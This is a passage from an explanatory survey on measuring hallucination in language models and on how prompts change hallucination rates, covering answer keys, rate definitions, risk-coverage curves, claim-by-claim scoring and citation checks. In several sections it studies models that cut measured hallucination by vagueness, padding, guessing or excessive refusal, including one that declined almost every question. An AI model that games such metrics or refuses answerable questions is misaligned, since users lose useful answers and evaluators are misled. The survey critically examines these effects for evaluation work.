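Some stored answers are wrong from the start and others go out of date. *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) describes an Arabic exam question whose answer key gave NATO 15 members, although it now has 32. In an Arabic set of school mathematics problems, a stored solution gave the wrong number of coins for the question. The team had three judge models audit 15 sets of questions and removed the 5.3% of items that all three flagged as flawed. This rule is cautious, but it would miss any error that one of the judges overlooked, and it could remove a sound question if all three made the same mistake.

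Errors in the answer key can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stored answers are wrong, and the model answers all 50 of those questions correctly with the baseline prompt. The grader counts 50 hallucinations. With a more cautious prompt, the model declines 20 of these questions and answers the other 30 correctly, so the grader counts 30. The measured hallucination rate drops by 2 percentage points because the false-alarm rate, in the notation of the previous section, fell, even though the model said nothing false on these questions with either prompt.

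Test questions can also be contaminated, meaning that they and their answers were in the model's training data. The model may have memorized them, in which case its hallucination rate will look lower than it would on fresh questions. Contamination affects both of the prompts being compared, so it doesn't necessarily favour either, but it can hide a real improvement because the better prompt has fewer errors left to prevent.

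Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private to reduce this risk, and it published a new sample with v1.1. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page reports that, at launch, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, and the average difference was 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be the most likely explanation.

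### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

Even with a perfect answer key, "hallucination rate" can mean several things. Suppose a model is given 100 questions. With the baseline prompt, it gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and declines 10. With the test prompt, it gets 35 right and 15 wrong, and declines 50.

| Measure | Baseline prompt | Test prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 40% | 15% | 63% |
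| Wrong answers, as a share of attempts | 44% | 30% | 33% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of non-correct responses | 80% | 23% | 71% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 50% | 35% | 30% |

Someone advertising the prompt could truthfully say it cut hallucination by 33%, 63% or 71%, but none of these figures shows that the model also gave 30% fewer right answers.

The share of all questions shows how many false answers users will receive. The share of attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. The share of non-correct responses, which Artificial Analysis uses, shows how often the model answers anyway when it doesn't have the right answer. This last rate can rise when a model learns more correct answers. If the baseline model learned the answers to the 10 questions it used to decline, it would get 60 right and 40 wrong. It would give no more false answers than before,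 but its hallucination rate would rise from 80% to 100%.

The table below combines figures from Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard with those in its October report on Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some entries are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point, or by several points for Fable's hallucination rate. Each model ran at the reasoning setting shown.

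| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ non-correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has far fewer questions left to get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard (8%), presumably because it declines most of the questions. The rate can also change with the reasoning setting. Carbon's is 11% on high and 4% on medium. Someone who changed this setting while comparing prompts could easily attribute the difference to the prompt.

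In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked random people, places and works from Wikidata, an open database, and asked 25 models for a short overview of each that included three particular facts. A small model picked out the refusals. Software then compared each remaining answer with the subject's Wikipedia description and labelled it "aligned" if the two were similar enough and hallucinated if not.

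Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave aligned answers to 38.8% of the questions. But Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and Gemma only 2.5%, so their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7% of all questions. As a share of attempted questions, the rates were much closer, at 43.6% and 60.2%. As a share of all responses that weren't aligned, they were 49% and 96%.

"Aligned" is a weak standard because it only means that the answer seems to be about the right subject. The software agreed with people on about 79% of answers, and in a later check, roughly half of the requested facts were wrong or missing for both models. Still, the gap between the two rates comes almost entirely from how often the models declined to answer.

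A hallucination rate based only on attempted questions can make a cautious model look better than it is. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 mini hallucinated on 7.7% of its attempts and GPT-5 on 8.2%, but GPT-5 mini declined half the questions and GPT-5 declined a tenth. As a result, GPT-5 gave an aligned answer to about 83% of all the questions, and GPT-5 mini to about 46%.

### Better knowledge or fewer attempts

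A risk–coverage curve helps to separate these two explanations. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose each answer $i$ to the $N$ questions comes with a confidence score $c_i$, and one keeps only the answers that score at least $\tau$. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}}.$$

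Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if answers with higher confidence scores are more likely to be correct. A model that declined at random would have the same risk at every level of coverage. A later section covers whether a model's stated confidence is reliable.

In the 100-question example, the baseline has 90% coverage and 44% risk, and the test prompt has 50% coverage and 30% risk. If the model had dropped 40 of its 90 baseline answers at random, about 22 of the remaining 50 would have been wrong. With the test prompt only 15 were, so the model did better than chance at declining questions it would have got wrong. It may have been able to do this without the prompt. Counting the errors among the 50 baseline answers with the highest confidence would test this. If 15 are wrong, a simple confidence cut-off on the baseline answers works as well as the prompt. If 22 are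 wrong, the prompt has improved the choice of which questions to decline.

The results in *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates* (Barkley and van der Merwe, 2024) provide several points on such a curve, though the paper doesn't draw one. Barkley and van der Merwe tried a range of methods on a small model, Llama 3 8B, and graded the answers against the benchmarks' keys, counting every wrong answer as a hallucination. One method asked each question five times and declined to answer if the responses contradicted each other. Another had the model write and answer a checking question, then declined to answer if the result contradicted the model's first answer. A third added web search results to the prompt. The table shows average results on 1,000 trivia questions. "Temperature" is a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

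| Method | Coverage | Risk | Right answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, temperature 0.2 | 100% | 38% | 617 |
| Five samples, temperature 0.2 | 82% | 30% | 574 |
| Five samples, temperature 0.5 | 65% | 21% | 511 |
| Five samples, temperature 0.8 | 57% | 18% | 471 |
| Checking question, temperature 0.2 | 70% | 31% | 484 |
| Web search, temperature 0.2 | 100% | 32% | 676 |

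Here a higher temperature makes the five samples disagree more, so the model declines more often. Wrong answers fall from 246 to 100, but right answers also fall by 103.

The checking question and the five samples at temperature 0.2 had almost the same risk, but the checking question was the worse method because the model answered 12 percentage points fewer of the questions with it. It would have looked better on the number of hallucinations alone (214 against 246). Web search is the only method in the table that both reduced wrong answers and increased right ones, as new information should.

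The same study tested self-criticism on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions covering many subjects. One copy of the model criticized the first answer and another revised it. Wrong answers rose from 332 to 355 at the lowest temperature and from 333 to 383 at the highest. Barkley and van der Merwe ran each method only three times and did no significance tests. The smaller differences could be due to chance, but the differences in coverage are too large for that. The model is also old and small, so the results illustrate the trade-off better than they show what works now.

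### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' comparison with an exam applies to any benchmark scored only on accuracy. If each right answer earns 1 point, a model that guesses 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will gain about 3 points and make about 997 false statements. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to pick the one that guesses.

OpenAI's post announcing the paper gives an example from SimpleQA. The older model o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined to answer about half. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

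Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination benchmarks wouldn't solve this as long as the main benchmarks still reward guesses. They want the main benchmarks to adopt their scoring rule, which includes a stated confidence threshold. Stating the threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it. For example, a model that is 60% sure should answer at a threshold of 50% and decline at 75%. Asking the same questions at several thresholds would also show whether the model adjusts to them.

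The AA-Omniscience score has a fixed penalty of 1, which corresponds to a 50% threshold. In the 100-question example, the test prompt raises the score from 10 to 20 with this penalty but lowers it from 50 to 35 with no penalty. The two prompts tie when the penalty is 0.6, so the test prompt is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer surely does that much harm when the question is about a drug dose, but probably not in a pub quiz.

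Wei Xing (2025) objected in The Conversation that people would abandon a chatbot that declined a large share of their questions. This is a fair point about companies' incentives but a weaker objection to the scoring rule, because a benchmark can state a low threshold for casual questions and a high one for medical ones. A more serious worry is that models may not be able to follow a stated threshold at all.

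### Announcing the payoffs

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this proposal. They prompted the model to state its confidence and told it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than declining when $p-(1-p)>0.4$, or when $p$ is above 70%.

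They compared it with a plain question and with a simple instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. They took the questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and graded the answers against its key. Whenever a model declined to answer, they asked for its best guess. These guesses show how often the model would have been right if it had answered, which an ordinary benchmark can't show.

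Their figures for GPT-5 mini work out as follows. The last row shows the result of ranking the answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the top ones, as many as the model gave with I-CALM. This method uses no payoffs or principles.

| Method | Answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
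| "I don't know" instruction | 29% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 20% | 36% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 38% | 18% | 32% |

The simple instruction removed nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers, but also half of the right ones. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, which nearly eliminated hallucination but made the model useless as an assistant. The instruction affected Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite much less. It still answered 70% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 44% to 33%.

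I-CALM avoided the extreme caution, but its advantage on GPT-5 mini is less clear than the table makes it look. The announced payoffs favor answering only when the answer is at least 70% likely to be right. GPT-5 mini's answers were right about 64% of the time, so it was still answering too often. By those payoffs, it would have scored about 34 points per 100 questions with I-CALM and 45 with the simple instruction. The cut-off on stated confidence also did slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage.

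I-CALM did better on the other models. Zong and colleagues measure how well a model declines by adding the share of errors it withheld to the share of right answers it kept, and subtracting 1. This is Youden's index again, applied to the model's decisions instead of a judge's. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on this measure than the best alternative with the same coverage. Further tests showed that the payoff for declining had the strongest effect, while asking for confidence kept models from declining indiscriminately.

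With I-CALM, about 45% of GPT-5 mini's answers and forced guesses combined were correct, the same as with the plain question. So the prompt changed which answers the model gave without increasing how many it could get right, and that change can still be useful.

### Tests in which caution can't lose

A benchmark can't detect excessive caution if the model should decline every question. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, ran two tests, only one of which could detect it. That test had 50 items, 10 of which came with enough information to answer. In the other 40, the information was missing or contradictory, or the prompt pressed for a confident answer that the material didn't support. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the hallucination rate from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for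 GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first two models also declined one of the 10 answerable items. This shows that the instruction caused some needless refusals, but 10 answerable items are too few to estimate how often it would do so.

For the second test, Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, supplied no reference material and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. A program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would therefore have got a perfect score. The hallucination rate fell from 100% to 0% for the two GPT-4o models and from 100% to 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

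The grading rule increased the contrast further by counting replies as declining only if they began with the word "abstain". A model without the instruction had no reason to use that word, so the rule would have counted a reply of "I'm not sure" as a hallucination. The test therefore measures whether models obey an instruction to abstain, not how many false statements the instruction prevents.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in Communications Medicine, ran a more realistic test. They wrote 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that doesn't exist. They gave the cases to six models and counted a response as hallucinated if the model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real. When a prompt told the models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty, the average hallucination rate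 fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that a prompt can make models less willing to accept a false premise. Unlike Hintsanen's second test, the experiment used a rule that applied equally to both prompts, and a model could pass by pointing out the false detail and still giving useful advice. But every case contained an invented detail, so a model that distrusted all unfamiliar terms would also do well. In a hospital, the same model might dismiss a real but rare test. Adding cases with obscure but real details would show how often this happens. The experiment also didn't measure how much the prompt helps with ordinary questions that contain no false details, where any false content would come from the model.

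### Expert personas

Many people begin a prompt with a line like "You are an expert physician", hoping for more accurate answers. Researchers have mostly tested this with multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the model's choice against the answer key. The model can't decline to answer, so it can give fewer wrong answers only by giving more right ones.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions with four families of open models. On average, adding a persona did not improve accuracy. Picking the best persona for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but this apparent gain is another case of the winner's curse. None of the paper's methods for choosing a persona in advance did much better than picking at random.

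Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Playing Pretend* with newer models and harder questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas again made little difference to most models' accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered accuracy.

So there's little reason to expect an expert persona to make a model know more. It could still affect how often a model declines to answer an open-ended question, or how confidently it phrases a guess, and multiple-choice tests can't detect either.

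## Checking long answers claim by claim

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a single sentence in a biography or report can mix true and false claims. To grade long answers, researchers split them into single claims, check each claim against evidence, and report the share that the evidence supports, which is called factual precision.

### One biography, step by step

Suppose a user asks a model for a short biography of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, and it writes:

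> Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. She translated an article about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine and added notes longer than the article. The Royal Society awarded her a medal for this work. She died in 1852.

A language model usually splits the text into claims. The next step is to rewrite each claim so that it can be understood and looked up on its own. For example, "She died in 1852" becomes "Ada Lovelace died in 1852". Software then searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each claim, and a judge model reads the passages and labels the claim.

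| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Label |
|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace was born in London | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace added notes to her translation of the article | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace's notes were longer than the article | Supported |
| The Royal Society awarded Ada Lovelace a medal for her translation and notes | Not supported |
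| Ada Lovelace died in 1852 | Supported |

The evidence supports six of the seven claims, so the precision is 86%. The medal is a fabrication.

The score depends on how finely the splitter divides sentences. It could have divided the medal sentence into three claims: that Lovelace received a medal, that it came from the Royal Society, and that it was for the translation. One fabrication would then count as three errors, and the precision of the same text would be 6 out of 9, or 67%. If a test prompt changes the model's style so that the splitter divides its false sentences into fewer claims, the score will rise even though the answers are no more accurate.

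"Not supported" also covers true claims for which the search found no evidence. Precision therefore measures how faithful an answer is to the reference source, and it approaches factual correctness only when that source is nearly complete.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies and had people check each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT, and 71.5% from Perplexity AI, which could search the web. Errors were more common for obscure people and later in a biography.

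Because human checking is expensive, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version and reported an error rate below 2%. That figure is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, so wrong labels on individual claims can cancel out. Errors that cancel on the baseline's answers may not cancel once fewer claims are false, so the grader can understate an improvement.

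Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the method beyond biographies in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their LongFact test has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Their grader, SAFE, checks each claim with several Google searches, basing each new query on earlier results. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19.

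If SAFE and the annotators were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be about 93% and the annotators' about 77%. That assumption is generous, because two graders can make the same mistake. The comparison also favours SAFE, because it could search the whole web, while the human labels came from Min and colleagues' study, which used Wikipedia as the reference. It's reasonable to conclude that SAFE can replace crowd workers for this kind of claim, but the result doesn't show how it compares with an expert who has the same search engine and enough time.

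### Repairing the splitting and the search

Much of the later work deals with the claims themselves. The original method splits the whole answer into claims, including advice and opinions that no search could settle. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that can be verified. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows that checking claims separately can miss errors in a biography that combines true facts about two people with the same name, because each claim has support even though the biography as a whole matches neither person.

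Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, test how well a splitter extracts claims from an answer. They check whether the original sentence implies each extracted claim, whether the claims cover everything checkable in the answer, and whether each claim keeps the context it needs. Their method, Claimify, skips sentences that it can't interpret with confidence. This prevents the grader from checking claims based on a misreading, but it also leaves the skipped sentences' claims out of the score. If a test prompt makes the model write more ambiguously, more of its sentences will go unchecked.

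*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite fault, in which the splitter loses a relation between facts. If an answer says that someone resigned because of a scandal, a splitter might record the resignation and the scandal, both true, and miss the false claim that one caused the other. Hu, Long and Wang found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025) that smaller claims are easier to check but each extra split can introduce an error, so finer splitting is not always better.

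The search can fail as well. Alansari and Luqman conclude that checking against retrieved evidence works well for factual errors but is extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside source. Searching the web instead of Wikipedia leaves fewer true claims without support, but a web page may repeat the model's mistake. Search results also change over time, so a team comparing two prompts should grade both sets of answers in the same period and ideally reuse the same evidence when both prompts produce the same claim.

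Claims from one answer are not independent, because a model that confuses two people may get a dozen facts wrong at once. If each answer has $m$ claims and the correlation between two claims in an answer is $\rho$, the variance of the measured precision is about $1+(m-1)\rho$ times the variance for independent claims. With 20 claims per answer and $\rho=0.2$, this factor is 4.8, so 1,000 claims from 50 answers provide about as much information as 208 independent claims.

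### How precision can rise without more truth

Suppose a model makes 20 claims about a person with the baseline prompt, 14 of them true, and 10 claims with the test prompt, 9 of them true. Precision rises from 70% to 90%. False claims fall from 6 to 1, but true claims also fall, from 14 to 9.

The test prompt improved precision more than deleting half the baseline's claims at random, which would have left about seven true and three false. But the improvement may come mostly from stopping early. Errors are more common late in a biography, so a length limit could raise precision without any instruction about accuracy. Giving the baseline prompt the same limit would test this.

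A model can also make its claims vaguer. If it doesn't know when someone was born, "in the nineteenth century" is safer than "on 4 March 1843". This does reduce the number of false claims, and readers may welcome that, but they also learn less. If four of the baseline's six false claims became vague enough to be true, its precision would rise from 70% to 90% with the number of claims unchanged.

Repetition and trivial claims raise the score too. If the baseline answer gained 20 claims such as "she was a person" and "she lived on Earth", its precision would be 34 out of 40, or 85%, with all six false claims still there. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this weakness and proposed a filter that keeps only distinct, informative claims.

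Abstention can have the same effect when the average includes only the answers a model gives, as in Min and colleagues' definition. As with short questions, a model that declines to write about obscure people will score higher even if its answers about famous people are no more accurate.

Models learn these shortcuts when developers train them to maximise precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that using FActScore alone as the training reward led to less detailed and less relevant answers. They added rewards for detail and relevance, and the resulting model hallucinated less and gave more detail. Their experiment tested training, not prompts, but trying fifty prompts and keeping the one with the highest precision selects for the same shortcuts.

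### Counting what an answer leaves out

Recall is the share of the wanted facts that an answer contains. It is harder to measure than precision, because someone has to decide which facts an answer should include. Wei, Yang and colleagues avoid listing them by choosing a number $K$ of true claims that a reader would want. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$ checked, precision is $P=S/T$, recall is $R_K=\min(S/K,\,1)$, and the combined score is

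$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

or zero if no claim is supported. When $S$ is no larger than $K$, this simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$.

In the example of 14 out of 20 against 9 out of 10, the test prompt scores higher than the baseline only if $K$ is 11 or less. If a reader wants 10 facts, the baseline scores 0.82 and the test prompt 0.90. If the reader wants 20, the scores are 0.70 and 0.60. Wei, Yang and colleagues set $K$ to 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of facts in their models' answers. These values favour long answers, so they would be a strange choice for a chatbot that people ask for quick summaries. A team should choose $K$ before seeing the results, or report the score for several values.

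This measure still treats all true claims as equally useful. An answer about a scientist would get full credit for $K$ true statements about their childhood home, even if it never mentioned the science. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compare answers with reference lists of facts, which they took from human-written answers and from strong models. They found that high precision did not always come with high recall. A reference list can also be incomplete, but it shows which of its facts an answer leaves out.

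Rewarding completeness, on the other hand, encourages padding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example from HealthBench, which grades health answers against lists of desirable points. GPT-5.1's raw score was 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, while GPT-5.4 scored 55.7 with 2,275. OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and after this adjustment GPT-5.4 led by 54.0 to 50.9. HealthBench doesn't measure hallucination as such, but the reversal shows how much length alone can affect scores.

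### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known prompting experiment with a claim-by-claim score is *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023). The model first drafts an answer and then writes questions that would check the draft's facts. It answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft, because a model tends to repeat a mistake that appears in its prompt. Finally, it compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version. The model has no search engine, so the method can work only if it answers a short, direct question more accurately than it states the same fact in a long text.

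This was true of Llama 65B, the model they tested. When it listed people who fit a description, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The table below shows results for biographies from the automatic version of FActScore. The last two rows are approximate because they are products of averages.

| Per biography | Baseline prompt with examples | Chain-of-Verification |
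|---|---|---|
| Precision | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Claims | 16.6 | 12.3 |
| Supported claims | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Unsupported claims | 7.3 | 3.5 |

Chain-of-Verification made the answers a quarter shorter, and nearly all the lost claims were unsupported. It removed about 3.8 unsupported claims and 0.5 supported ones, whereas cutting 4.3 claims at random would have removed about 1.9 unsupported and 2.4 supported. This is good evidence that the method improved accuracy for this model, provided the automatic grader scored both sets of biographies the same way.

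The results on lists were less favourable. Wrong names fell from 2.95 per question to 0.68, and precision rose from 17% to 36%, but right names also fell from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third, which the paper calls relatively small. It is small compared with the drop in wrong names.

It is uncertain whether newer models gain as much. On short trivia questions, Barkley and van der Merwe's similar checking question removed 169 wrong answers per thousand from Llama 3 8B, but also 133 right ones. That trade-off is much worse than in the biographies, but here the model could only keep or withdraw its answer, not revise it.

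Stronger models also make fewer false claims for a prompt to correct. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* reports a hallucination rate of 1.0% on FActScore for GPT-5 in thinking mode, compared with 5.7% for the older o3. Even if Chain-of-Verification again removed half the false claims, GPT-5's precision would rise by only half a percentage point, which few studies could distinguish from noise. Prompts can probably help more when a model can't search. In OpenAI's LongFact results, as reported by Human Progress, 0.8% of GPT-5's claims were wrong when it could browse the web, and it performed worse when it couldn't.

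### "According to…" prompting

In *"According to . . ."*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tested a much simpler strategy. They added an instruction such as "according to Wikipedia" to a question but put no documents in the prompt, hoping the model would draw on text it had seen in training.

QUIP-Score is the share of an answer's 25-character sequences that appear verbatim in a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia. It does not check the answer's claims. Instructing models to draw on such sources generally raised the score and often improved accuracy on question-answering tests. Instructions to avoid those sources lowered the score.

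The experiment shows that a prompt can make a model quote more, but quoting is only loosely related to truth. The phrase "was awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics" appears in Wikipedia many times, so all its 25-character sequences count as matches even if the sentence is about somebody who never won. A correct sentence in the model's own words may score close to zero. QUIP-Score is the share of an answer's sequences that match, so it also doesn't show whether the answer became shorter. The gains in question-answering accuracy are better evidence that the instruction helps, though they come from short answers by models from 2023 or earlier. Testing whether it reduces hallucination in long answers from a current model would require checking the claims in answers under both prompts and reporting the number of claims.

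### How laboratories test realistic conversations

Biographies and encyclopedia topics are convenient to check, but people use chatbots for many other things, so OpenAI also measures errors on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model with web access extracts the claims and looks for errors. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card (2025) that people who independently assessed the claims agreed with the judge model 75% of the time. It also said that when staff inspected the disagreements, the model had tended to find more of the real errors than the people had.

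OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from that card, is unusually informative because it includes the number of correct claims. The last column here is a rough calculation from the others.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
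| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 thinking gave about 6% fewer correct claims than o3 and about 70% fewer incorrect ones, so shorter answers explain very little of the improvement. Shorter answers could explain more of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 main, which gave 13% fewer correct claims and 38% fewer incorrect ones. A study comparing two prompts could also report the numbers of correct and incorrect claims.

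The share of answers that contain an error depends strongly on their length. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, 18% of 20-claim answers contain an error ($1-0.99^{20}$), compared with 10% of 10-claim answers. A prompt that halves answer length will nearly halve this share without making any claim more reliable.

The two rates can also give different impressions of the same change. Aigazine describes OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40 percent. Compared with GPT-5.1 Thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 47%, and the share of responses with a major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a relative reduction of 34%. Compared with GPT-5 Thinking, the reductions were 27% and 21%.

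To evaluate GPT-5.6, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured whether the new response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI notes that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and do not represent ordinary use.

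Flagged conversations are a good source of hard cases, but they can exaggerate the benefit of a prompt. Suppose a model gives a wrong date in 10% of its attempts at a question, and a team collects 100 conversations in which it did. If the team reruns the same model with the same prompt, only about 10 of the new answers will contain the error. Errors would appear to have fallen by 90%, although nothing had changed. The team therefore needs to rerun the baseline prompt alongside the new one. If all the flagged answers came from the baseline, the collection will still overrepresent that prompt's weak points, so it should also include errors flagged under the new prompt.

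OpenAI also takes a sample of past conversations, has both the old and new models regenerate the final response, and labels the results automatically. This design would work well for comparing prompts, since both versions would face the same realistic requests. It works less well for rare errors. OpenAI gave little weight to an apparent increase in fabricated facts, partly because the judge model for that category has lower precision, meaning a larger share of its flags are false alarms. If one response in 1,000 contains a fabrication and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the responses without one, about five of every six flags will be wrong.

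Reports of new models often give only the relative reduction in hallucinations. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Both figures compare the same two models, so the choice of test set alone changed the reported reduction by about 15 percentage points.

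A trade report, *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026), gives a larger figure. It puts the factual error rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at 16.7%, down from 53.6%, but doesn't name the model that had the higher rate. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) attributes the 53.6% to the previous version, GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison used an internal OpenAI test at low reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* also calls the new model "a significant step up on factuality" from its predecessor.

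The drop of 36.9 points, a 69% relative reduction, is too large to be explained by a modest grader error. Its meaning for users is less clear. Blake takes 16.7% to mean that one response in six fails, but Crónica Viva gives only an "error rate", which could also be a share of claims. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions a gain on an internal test that uses prompts designed to trick models. If this is the same test, both rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

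None of this shows whether a prompt works, because GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra are different models. Blake's article places the figure beside the effect of an instruction to flag uncertainty, so a reader could easily mistake the two percentages for results of competing methods measured on the same scale.

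## Checking whether cited sources exist and support the text

Many prompts ask the model to name a source for each claim. "Checking the citations" can then mean checking any of four things: whether the source exists, whether it is cited with the right details, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the sentence is true.

### Four questions about one reference

Suppose a model writes the following, with a reference invented for this example:

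> According to Marlowe and Finch's "Afternoon caffeine and sleep onset" (*Journal of Sleep Habits*, 2018), coffee after 4 p.m. delays sleep by about 40 minutes.

If no such article exists, the reference is fabricated. If the article exists but Marlowe wrote it alone in 2016, the reference passes the existence check but gets details wrong, though a reader could probably still find the article. Even if the details are right, the article may be about caffeine tablets at bedtime, so it doesn't support a sentence about afternoon coffee. Or it may report a delay of exactly 40 minutes in nine volunteers, while larger trials found 10 minutes. The source then supports the sentence, but the sentence is false.

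A sentence can also be true even if the model invented its source. If the larger trials had found 40 minutes, the model would have stated a fact but made up the evidence for it. Support is a form of reference faithfulness in which the model chose the reference, and it is separate from truth, which is factual correctness.

### How a look-up works

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) checked 9,281 references from 50 survey papers about language models. If a reference had a DOI (a permanent code that publishers register for an article), software looked it up and compared the registered title with the cited one. It did the same with identifiers from the preprint server arXiv. If neither confirmed the reference, the software searched two large databases, Crossref and OpenAlex. A title at least 85% similar to the cited one could count as a match, and one between 50% and 85%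 as a partial match.

For the 326 references still in doubt, the software searched again and compared the authors' surnames. İlter then reviewed each case with help from an AI assistant, searching publishers' websites and the wider web for the less obvious ones. This procedure checks whether a source exists and whether some of the citation's details are correct. İlter did not attempt to check whether the sources support the text, which requires reading them.

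Showing that a cited work doesn't exist is harder than showing that it does. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) searched several databases by hand. If they found nothing, they checked the journal's website, looking through the volume and issue where the article should have been.

### Real works that look invented

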